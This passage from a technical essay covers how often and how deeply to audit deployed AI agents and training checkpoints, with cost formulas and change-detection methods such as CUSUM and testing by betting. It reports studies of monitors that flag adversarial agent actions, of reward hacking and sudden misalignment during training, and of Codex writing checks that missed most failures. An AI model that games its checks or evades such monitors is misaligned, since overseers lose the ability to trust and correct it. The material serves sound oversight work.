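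A pass from an imperfect audit is also weaker evidence of health than a fresh repair. Kaio and Osaki show that with a constant failure rate, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, which should all be equal. In one of their examples, where inspections miss 10% of failures and never raise a false alarm, the best schedule waits 15.1 days after a known healthy start and 13.4 days after each pass. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) gives an exact solution for any failure distribution, including for tests that take time.

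All of these results require misses to be independent, which is often doubtful for AI systems. An auditor who runs the same test questions each time will usually miss the same faults again. Suppose the audit always finds half of all faults and never finds the rest. The detection probability is again 0.5, but only the detectable faults matter for the schedule, and they start at half the overall rate. The best interval becomes √(1,000/5) = 14.1 days, which is longer than with a perfect audit. If misses were independent, it would be 5.8 days.

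The invisible faults run until something other than an audit reveals them. If that takes 60 days on average, they cost $300 a day however often the company audits. The company would gain far more from a different kind of audit than from a better timetable. A company can find out whether repeating its audits would help by planting known faults in a copy of the agent and auditing it several times. Repetition helps if the audits find different faults each time, but if they always miss the same ones, they share a blind spot.

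Users can also reveal faults. Sengupta (1980), in *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed*, studies a system that shows symptoms some time after it fails, unless an inspection finds the failure first. If users in the running example report a fault after 20 days on average, with the same chance of a report every day, the best interval rises to about 12 days. If the average wait for a report is below √(*c*/(λ*d*)), or 7.1 days, no schedule of audits is worthwhile. Scheduled audits are therefore most valuable for faults that users don't notice or have no reason to report, such as a security weakness or flattery by the agent.

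### Harm that speeds up

Some faults do more damage each day, for example when an agent writes faulty code and other programs come to depend on it. Suppose that a fault that lasts *x* days costs *gx*² in total. If its start is equally likely at any moment between two perfect audits, the average of *x*² is *T*²/3, so the cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda g T^2}{3}$$

The minimum follows a cube-root rule:

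$$T^* = \left(\frac{3c}{2\lambda g}\right)^{1/3}$$

If *g* is $200, a ten-day fault costs $20,000, as in the running example. The best interval is then 9.1 days, which is close to 10, but the cost is no longer symmetrical around it. Doubling the interval adds 67% to the total, while halving it adds 42%, so a company that is unsure should lean towards auditing too often. The best interval is also less sensitive to the fault rate, which has to rise eightfold before the interval halves.

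Viscolani describes Keller's method for any loss that grows with the delay. The method uses the loss at the average delay, *T*/2, which here gives *T*²/4 rather than the true average loss of *T*²/3. This underestimates the harm from long delays and makes the interval about 10% too long.

### One budget for many agents

A company with several agents may be unable to afford the best interval for each. At the best split of a fixed budget, an extra dollar prevents the same amount of damage wherever the company spends it. If the company audits an agent *f* times a day, the damage is λ*d*/(2*f*) a day, and an extra dollar a day spent on audits reduces it by λ*d*/(2*cf*²). Making this equal for all agents gives

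$$f \propto \sqrt{\frac{\lambda d}{c}}$$

The table applies this to three agents with a budget of $90 a day. Each develops a fault every 200 days and costs $500 to audit, but they differ in how much damage a fault does.

| Agent | Damage rate | Best interval without a budget limit | Interval on $90 a day | Damage per day on $90 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $2,000 | 10 days | 25 days | $125 |
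| Payments agent | $18,000 | 3.3 days | 8.3 days | $375 |
| Note-taking agent | $500 | 20 days | 50 days | $63 |

The tight budget makes every interval 2.5 times as long. Total damage is about $563 a day, compared with $854 if the company audits all three agents equally often. Auditing in proportion to risk, with nine times as many audits for the payments agent as for the one in the running example, also leads to $854 of damage a day, because it shortens gaps that are already short and leaves too few audits for the less risky agents. These two policies always lead to the same total damage when an audit costs the same for every agent.

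The calculation treats the agents' faults as independent. If all three run on the same model, a change to it could affect them all at once, and auditing one would provide evidence about the others.

Aral considers a similar question in disease screening. Women with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations have a higher risk of breast cancer and may benefit from a different screening schedule. An audit team has the same reason to group its agents by risk before setting a common interval.

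### Measuring drift in a deployed agent

Applying these formulas requires data on how often real agents change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports such data for Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They used a checklist covering nine areas, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation.

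Where Barlow and colleagues have sudden breakdowns, Zhang and Esposito model reliability as a quantity that drifts. Write $R_t$ for the agent's reliability in week *t*:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + g_t + \eta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the effect of deliberate repairs, and $\eta_t$ is a random change with mean zero and variance *v*. It covers everything missing from the firm's own records, such as unlogged settings, silent updates by the model's host and shifts in who is being interviewed. After *s* weeks without an audit, the variance of the firm's estimate has grown by *vs*. If *P* is the variance left just after an audit, and *k* converts variance into the weekly cost of acting on a wrong estimate, the average cost per week of auditing every *T* weeks is

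$$\frac{c}{T} + k\left(P + \frac{vT}{2}\right)$$

When each batch is large enough for sampling error to matter little, the best interval is

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kv}}$$

This is the square-root rule again, with *kv* in place of λ*d*. Uncertainty about a drifting agent builds up steadily between audits, just as the expected damage from undetected faults does.

To measure drift, the researchers had to separate changes in the agent from changes in reviewers. One reviewer joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague's for the same batches, so the raw scores showed almost no trend, although the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The researchers could make this adjustment because one reviewer scored part of every batch. Without that overlap, the firm could have mistaken a stricter reviewer for a fault in the agent.

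Excluding the jumps at the firm's three logged releases, reliability moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. At that rate, the uncertainty after about five weeks without an audit is as large as the biggest change seen at any release, 0.20 standard deviations. The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a statistical range of 1 to 21 weeks. Once the researchers allowed for a single jump in late May, which matched no logged release, they found no clear sign of further drift in the overall score. A model of sudden changes may therefore suit this agent better than a model of drift, and five weeks is a rough guide to how long the firm's evidence stayed useful.

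Zhang and Esposito do not calculate a best interval, because they did not observe what a wrong estimate costs. Solving the formula for that cost shows how large it would have to be to justify the firm's schedule. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. At the measured rate of drift, fortnightly audits are best if misjudging reliability by 0.20 standard deviations costs roughly $10,000 a week. That is plausible for a firm that conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week, but the calculation leaves out the engineers' time.

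In the same study, reviewers' overall impression on a test channel for unreleased versions fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely moved. Scoring more often with the checklist alone would have missed the decline.

### Audits need repairs

Zhang and Esposito prove that an audit programme does not reduce losses if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what the audits find. If the firm makes no repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, reliability changes in the same way over time with or without audits, and the firm loses what it spent on the programme.

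More repair capacity does not always make audits more valuable. In one of their examples, exactly one of two possible faults is present, and each is equally likely. The fault costs 10 and a repair costs 1. A firm that can make both repairs will do so without an audit, for a net gain of 8. An audit raises the gain to 9 by avoiding the unnecessary repair, so it is worth 1. A firm that can make only one repair has to guess without an audit, for an expected net gain of 4. An audit that identifies the fault raises that gain to 9, so it is worth 5.

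At micro1, findings seem to have come faster than repairs. The firm received findings every fortnight but released only three changes to the agent's behaviour in five months. After the April release, the rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which fits the improvement in the scores. The firm had no unaudited agent for comparison, so these figures don't show that the audits caused the improvement. The researchers estimate that if each complaint costs $100 to handle, the audit programme pays for itself if it accounts for at least 18% of September's reduction in complaints.

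In the running example, the company repairs every fault as soon as an audit finds it. If each repair instead takes three days, every fault costs $6,000 more, but the best interval is still 10 days because the extra cost is the same for any schedule. Fixed release dates do change the best schedule. If the company can repair the agent only once every 30 days and cannot switch it off or restore an earlier version in the meantime, audits on days 10 and 20 save nothing. The company then needs one audit per release, timed just early enough for engineers to act on the result.

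## How much to examine in each audit

A company with a fixed budget for audits has to choose between reading a few of an agent's sessions often and reading many of them rarely. (A session is one run of the agent, from a user's request to the end of the task.)

### Sample size

Suppose a fault makes the agent misbehave in a share *p* of its sessions, and the auditor reads *n* sessions picked at random. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is

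$$q = 1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour at least once, an audit must examine *n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − *p*) sessions, where *p* is the share of sessions in which the behaviour occurs. This is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of sessions requires 149 sessions, and one that occurs in 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the reviewer recognises the behaviour only 80% of the time, the effective rate in the first example falls from 2% to 1.6%, and the required sample grows to 186.

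Random sampling is inefficient when misbehaviour is concentrated in a small share of responses. OpenAI's goblin mentions came mostly from a personality that produced 2.5% of responses, so an auditor would need about 4,000 random responses to get 100 from that personality. Sampling 100 of its responses directly would take far less work, but the auditor would have to suspect that personality already.

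The 95% target is a convention, and it is not always the cheapest choice. Suppose the $500 audit in the running example costs $200 to set up plus $2 for each of 150 sessions, and a fault shows in 2% of sessions. If each audit uses fresh sessions, its misses are independent, and the cost formula for imperfect audits gives these results:

| Sessions per audit | Detection probability | Best interval | Total cost per day |
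|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.1 days | $209 |
| 50 | 64% | 5.3 days | $113 |
| 100 | 87% | 7.8 days | $102 |
| 150 | 95% | 9.5 days | $105 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 12.6 days | $127 |

Setup accounts for most of the cost of a small audit, while part of the cost of a very large one goes to sessions that add almost nothing. If setup were free, the best plan would be to read about 16 sessions a day, one at a time, for a total cost of $63 a day.

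The best target for the chance of finding a fault in each audit is lower when the fault is rare. If a fault appears in only 0.1% of sessions but does the same damage, the best audit covers about 850 sessions every 12 days and finds the fault 57% of the time. A company that required a 95% chance of finding it would read 3,000 sessions every 33 days and pay $370 a day instead of $308.

### False alarms

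These calculations assume that one bad session proves a fault, but even a healthy agent makes some mistakes, and reviewers sometimes misjudge good work. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company that audits every 10 days gets about 2 false alarms a year, and one that audits daily gets about 18. The running example has 1.8 real faults a year, so with daily audits about 10 out of 11 alarms would be false.

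The company can demand stronger evidence of a fault as it audits more often. To average one false alarm a year, it can allow a 2.7% chance of a false alarm in each audit if it audits every 10 days, but only 0.27% if it audits daily. The stricter standard also makes each audit miss more faults.

Investigating false alarms costs money too. If each one takes $3,000 of engineers' time and each audit has a 5% chance of raising one, the cost of an audit rises by $150 on average. The best interval under the square-root rule then rises from 10 days to 11.4.

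Suppose a healthy agent gets 2% of its sessions wrong and a faulty one gets 6% wrong. In 150 sessions, the healthy agent would have 3 bad ones on average and the faulty agent 9. An auditor who raises the alarm at seven or more bad sessions has a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the fault. But this rule treats every audit separately, so an auditor who found six bad sessions in each of three successive audits would not raise the alarm, even though the three results together would be strong evidence of a fault.

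### Adding up the evidence

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey methods that carry evidence forward from one observation to the next. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For the agent above, it works like this:

1. The auditor specifies how often a healthy agent and a faulty one misbehave, here 2% and 6%.
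2. Each session gets a score, the logarithm of how much likelier its result is from a faulty agent than from a healthy one. A bad session scores ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10, and a good one scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042.
3. The auditor adds each score to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. The auditor raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*.

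In symbols, with $\ell(X_n)$ for the score of session *n*, the total is

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n))$$

One bad session raises the total by about as much as 26 good ones lower it. The average score is −0.019 while the agent is healthy, so the total stays near zero, and +0.027 once the agent is faulty, so the total climbs. Resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero keeps a long good record from hiding a recent change.

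There are two main ways to define the best detection rule. Albert Shiryaev's criterion treats the start of the fault as random, usually with the same chance in every period. The best rule is then the one with the shortest average delay, subject to a limit on the probability of raising the alarm before the fault begins. That rule updates the probability that a fault has begun after every observation and raises the alarm when the probability passes a threshold. This criterion suits a company with a good estimate of its fault rate.

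Without such an estimate, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out. Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion therefore uses the average run to a false alarm, which is the average number of observations a healthy system produces before one occurs. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the aim as minimising the worst-case average detection delay for a given average run. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) arrives at similar measures for an inspector who announces the procedure to someone who might cheat. Under its assumptions, the inspector should minimise the average run to an alarm when the other side cheats, for a given average run when it complies.

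When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run between false alarms})}{D}$$

*D* is the information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the average score once the fault is present. In the example, *D* = 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267. If the company accepts one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, the delay is 11.5/0.0267, or about 430 sessions. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 86 sessions. Smaller changes take much longer to detect: for a rise from 2% to 4%, *D* is 0.0079 and the delay is about 1,450 sessions.

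How long it takes to check 430 sessions depends on how many are checked each day. At 15 a day, the same rate as 150 every 10 days, it takes about four weeks. If software checks all of an agent's 1,000 daily sessions, it takes about ten hours.

The formula is conservative here. A threshold of ln(100,000) = 11.5 guarantees an average of at most one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, but a closer calculation gives an actual average of about one per 8 million. Lowering the threshold to about 7.2 raises the rate to one per 100,000 and cuts the detection delay to about 250 sessions. An auditor with records of normal behaviour can tune the threshold by simulation.

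The method also depends on a good description of what a fault looks like. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a language model starts making things up in an answer. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 measured features needed 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) to detect this, while the theoretical minimum was 1.3. Xie and colleagues describe versions that search or average over many possible faults, but these require more computing.

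Another assumption is that observations are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a realistic model should let each interaction depend on earlier ones. With a threshold of 7.2, one user with an unusual task could set off the alarm by producing seven bad sessions in a row.

### When each observation costs money

Reading every session is wasteful while nothing looks wrong. Banerjee and Veeravalli's DE-CuSum method (*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, 2012) lets the running total fall below zero, and the auditor skips observations while it climbs back to zero at a fixed rate. Stronger evidence of health therefore leads to a longer break. According to *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014), skipping doesn't make false alarms more frequent, because the total is never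 higher than it would be under ordinary CUSUM.

In the 2%-to-6% example, a good session takes the total from zero to −0.042. If the total climbs back by 0.014 for each skipped session, the auditor skips three sessions and then reads another. A bad session takes the total from zero to 1.10, and the auditor then reads every session until it is back at zero. The auditor reads about 42% of a healthy agent's sessions this way. The delay rises from about 250 sessions to about 320, but it would be nearly 600 if the auditor read the same share at random.

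An auditor can also switch to a cheaper check instead of skipping one. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, use the better check while the total is zero or above and the cheaper one while it is below zero, and they limit how many cheap checks can run in a row. They prove that the worst-case average delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the better check. The proof assumes that the cheaper check can also detect the change, but a keyword filter, for example, can't detect a fault that produces none of its keywords.

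*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It runs CUSUM alarms on records of the agent's activity and uses a language model as a judge only when a case needs closer examination.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after every batch of data, and stops at the first positive result, will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the model's behaviour has changed. The bets are set so that the bettor can't expect to gain if nothing has changed, in which case the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5% (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check after every prompt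 and raise the alarm at $20.

Richter and colleagues tested this on three small open models after fine-tuning away their safety training. The test compared the toxicity of the original and altered models' answers. Hundreds of prompts were often enough to detect the change, and for Llama 3 the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. False positives stayed below 5%. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

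A single bet works badly for long-term monitoring because the bettor loses money while the agent is healthy. In the 2%-to-6% example, the best bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by 3 after a bad session and by 0.96 after a good one. If the fault is present from the start, the bettor reaches $20 after about 112 sessions. If the fault begins after 1,000 healthy sessions, the bettor has less than a millionth of a cent left by then, and detecting the fault takes more than 800 further sessions.

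*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts a new $1 bet at every observation and adds up the wealth from all the bets. In the ideal case, raising the alarm when the total reaches $100,000 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 observations between false alarms. The method can keep changing its guess about what has shifted, including by asking a language model for ideas. The researchers have to estimate normal behaviour from a sample, so the guarantee is approximate, but samples as small as 30 worked well in their experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

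An auditor who knows what to look for can detect secret training from very few answers. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a host that secretly trains a model to give longer answers because customers pay by the token. The auditor trains a similar model, then compares how likely each answer is under that model and under the honest one. With a 5% limit on false alarms, detection took an average of 1.08 answers for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 to 6.6 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. These results are close to a best case because the auditor knew the host's motive and had access to the honest model.

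### Silent changes behind an API

Some checks are so cheap that a customer can run them every hour and use them to decide when a full audit is needed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the check compares their averages over two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples. A change can therefore take up to a day to show fully. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods that were also less accurate.

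The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, or one every 14 months. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two said they could not share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached also return probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, against $67 for the closest alternative at similar accuracy. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the method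 found changes at eight. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and counting rules, so their figures give only a rough range for how often a hosted model changes.

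Not every change is a fault. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, including video games and server management, and then changed the conditions in which the programs ran. In three of the tasks, a general monitor that had learned from 20 normal runs missed at most 18% of failures, but it also raised the alarm in 52% to 69% of cases where the program still worked despite the change. A simpler rule, which raised the alarm when successes fell below half their normal level, missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised false alarms in at most 11% of working cases. This rule is probably the better choice where an auditor can measure success directly.

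The agents' own checks were much worse. Those written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of failures in four of the five tasks. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back only if a check failed, the share of failures missed in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to zero in a task using office apps.

### Two-stage auditing

When a language model does the reviewing, the cost depends on how much it reads and how often. Under the cost formula in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), reading each message once costs no more than one pass through the whole record, while rereading everything so far after each of 40 equally long messages costs about 20 times as much. A two-stage audit saves money by using a cheap filter to choose what the language model reviews.

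*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests this on recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. Its filter uses simple rules, such as flagging an outgoing message that follows access to sensitive data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviews each flagged action and what the agent did before it. The researchers had a language model improve the filter's rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed and falsely flagged runs. They then tested the system on 149 runs of new tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

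| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Filter before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Filter after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter caught 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66 when every run was fully reviewed, and used 69% fewer tokens. This is a good trade for a company that can't fully review every run. With the same number of tokens, it could fully review a random 31% of runs, which would catch only about 25% of the unsafe ones. Tuning was essential because the original filter missed most unsafe runs and saved less than a third of the tokens.

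The researchers examined ten unsafe runs that only the full review caught. In five, the filter had skipped the decisive action, including two browser clicks that the records identified only by number. In the other five, the language model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better filter rules would help only with the first five.

Some detections were accidental, because the researchers counted a detection each time the reviewing model's provider refused to process a record with harmful content. Without these refusals, the tuned system's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full review's as low as 64.2%. A different reviewing model might therefore give quite different results.

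The apparent drop in false alarms is also uncertain, because there were only 68 safe runs, of which 4 were flagged instead of 8. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are much rarer than in this test. If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, 10,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 590 false ones at the tuned system's test rates. The company could track alarms with a CUSUM and respond when they become more frequent, instead of investigating each one. That would work for careless mistakes, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is about to delete a database.

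## Testing checkpoints during a training run

During a training run, a developer can save checkpoints on one schedule and test them on another. If a checkpoint proves faulty, the developer can go back to an earlier one.

### Ways to space the tests

Developers can schedule tests by calendar time, training steps or the amount of computation used. Rules based on computation often use *effective compute*, which adjusts for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same results from half as many operations, each operation counts double. Developers can also test when training enters a new stage, such as the start of reinforcement learning.

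A growth rule requires a test whenever compute has grown by a set factor since the last one. Between 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the end of a run at 10<sup>26</sup>, a fourfold rule gives three intermediate tests, at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a twofold rule gives six.

This logarithmic spacing suits abilities that improve by a similar amount with each doubling of compute, because it limits how far a model can improve between tests. But it does not give the shortest average delay. Suppose a run uses 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day for 100 days, and a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear in any doubling of compute after the first day. The developer can run only three tests before the final one on day 100.

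| Spacing | Days of the three tests | Largest growth in compute between tests | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth (fourfold) | 4, 16, 64 | 4-fold | 13.5 days |
| Equal steps in the square root of compute | 11, 30, 60 | 11-fold | 10.8 days |
| Equal time | 26, 51, 75 | 26-fold | 16.7 days |

The middle row follows from Keller's density for a changing fault rate. The chance that the ability appears on day *t* is proportional to 1/*t*, so the number of tests per day should be proportional to 1/√*t*. The fourfold rule has a longer average delay because it leaves 48 days between the tests on days 16 and 64. It is still better for a developer who mainly worries about a model being far more capable than the last one tested.

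The amount of compute also doesn't indicate what the model is learning from. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine checkpoints from five stages of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, could fix real software bugs. The success rate rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third, but the last two stages together added only about three percentage points. The third stage introduced records of agents at work and longer texts, so either could have caused the jump. Two thirds of the way through that stage, the rate had already reached 22.95%. A test on the first day of the stage would have been too early to detect this gain, and a test at the end would have detected it late, so developers should also test partway through each new stage.

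Late changes in the training data can matter as much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding text about aligned or misaligned AI at different points in training. Before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, misalignment rates changed most in the models that received the text in the last 9% or the last 1% of the run. The pattern was less clear after post-training. The last 9% of a run increases total compute by only a tenth, so a growth rule would not trigger a test.

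Testing at fixed time intervals is still useful because people find ways to get more out of a model after training ends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer, G42, for a testing interval that ignores effective compute, and suggests using these later improvements to justify the fixed period.

During reinforcement learning, changes in the reward can also determine when to test checkpoints. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* used a reward-based rule to choose 10 or 11 intermediate checkpoints per run for a word game and 5 to 7 for a task that tempts the model to flatter. This method concentrates tests where the reward is changing, but misses a fault that develops while the reward stays flat.

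### Gradual and sudden changes

The right gap between tests also depends on how fast a model can change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models with 154 public checkpoints per training run. These include steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. In one task, which was to continue a repeated string of numbers, the model's probability of answering correctly stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

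The researchers compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, each run with different random starting weights. The jump came at different times in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never came. On average, it came earlier in larger models. The main experiments measured each ability with a single prompt, which could make the jump look more sudden than it was, but the researchers report the same pattern with several prompts.

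A model can also be close to an ability without showing it. Attention patterns determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump in performance into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the improvement. If a checkpoint fails a test of a dangerous ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

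Training loss, the average error in the model's predictions, gives little warning of a new ability because it can fall smoothly while the ability arrives abruptly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests early-warning signals on 466 training runs in a simplified setting, where models suddenly learn a general rule. Alarms based on one signal also went off in similar-looking runs where the ability never arrived, and forecasts calibrated under one set of training conditions became unreliable under another. A developer could run an extra test when such a signal appears, but still needs the scheduled tests.

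Misalignment can also appear suddenly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models to write insecure code, which can make them express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. Each run lasted about 43 steps, and they tested a checkpoint roughly every five steps with 240 prompts. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed about as aligned as a control model trained on secure code until step 8, by which point it had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment until after step 24 in one run and step 12 in another.

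Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs on the coding data. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, after learning only 39% of the task on average. A test schedule that worked for the coding data would have been too late for the medical data. A rule that ties tests to growth in total compute would not have helped in either case, because a run of 43 steps adds almost nothing to a large model's total. Short fine-tuning runs need tests every few steps.

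Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, in which a model's alignment deteriorated last, after changes in its style and persona had peaked. An odd new writing style may therefore be a reason to test for misalignment.

Reward hacking varies even between runs with the same settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded every step of 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Predictions from five trial runs of the median onset in five further runs of the same recipe had an average error of 24%. A simulator based on ten runs of a smaller model had an error of 11%.

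A developer could use such a forecast to schedule tests before the likely onset, but should set the threshold well below half of all attempts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the onset as a range of training steps because the hacking emerged gradually. The range runs from the earliest to the latest step given by 12 pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for the gap between the model's score and the true quality of its work, and another for the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut.

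Automatic detectors can count reward hacks at every training step, so a rise in the count can serve as a trigger point for an audit. The audit should cover more than reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding by Taylor and colleagues that training a model to hack rewards can make it misaligned more broadly, even when the data contains no harmful content.

### How often to save

Large training runs crash often, and after a crash the developer restarts from the last saved checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), the training run for Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after each crash, but each save interrupts training.

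Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the best interval. Let *s* be the time for which a save interrupts training, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. There are *M*/*T* saves per failure, and the crash comes *T*/2 after the last save on average. With a restart time of *R*, the time lost per failure is

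$$\frac{M}{T}s + \frac{T}{2} + R$$

Setting the slope, $-Ms/T^2 + 1/2$, to zero gives the formula that J. W. Young published in 1974:

$$T^* = \sqrt{2sM}$$

This is the square-root rule again, with the time a save takes as the audit cost. J. T. Daly's later version replaces *M* with *M* + *R* and adds *s* to the result. At Llama 3's failure rate, if each save stopped training for 30 seconds, Young's formula would give an interval of about 14 minutes, and saves and repeated work would take up about 7% of the time. Most of a save can run in the background. If this cut the interruption to one second, the interval would fall to two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.3%.

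The formula works best when restarts are short compared with the time between failures. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects a failure every 30 minutes with 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes with 600,000, where a full restart could take over an hour. Such a cluster would spend less than a tenth of its time training, however well the developer timed the saves. Lee and colleagues propose giving several groups of machines the same pieces of work, so training can continue when one group fails.

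### Silent faults and verified checkpoints

Young's formula assumes that a failure stops the run, so every saved checkpoint predates it. Silent data corruption breaks this assumption because faulty hardware gives wrong results without an error message. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect Gemini's training every one to two weeks. Some errors fade as training continues, but others leave lasting damage. In experiments in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the training loss stayed similar while the weights drifted from their correct values. A checkpoint saved after such an error may contain the damage.

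Keeping several checkpoints helps only if the oldest was saved before the fault. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, prove that slow detection doesn't change the best saving interval if there is room to keep every checkpoint, because the delay wastes the same amount of time per fault whatever the interval. With limited room, saving more often can raise the risk of losing every good checkpoint. In one example, a ten-day computation keeps only its last three checkpoints, an error occurs every 8.8 hours, and detection takes about 18 minutes on average. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is around 100 minutes and the risk is 1 in 2,617. If a save takes one minute, the best interval falls to about half an hour and the risk rises to about 1 in 2.

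A *verified* checkpoint avoids this problem, because the developer checks the model just before saving it. Suppose the check takes time *v*, always finds the damage, and interrupts training, and the developer keeps only verified checkpoints. A silent fault then costs a whole interval of work instead of half, because detection comes only at the next check. The share of time lost is (*s* + *v*)/*T* + *T*/*M*, which gives

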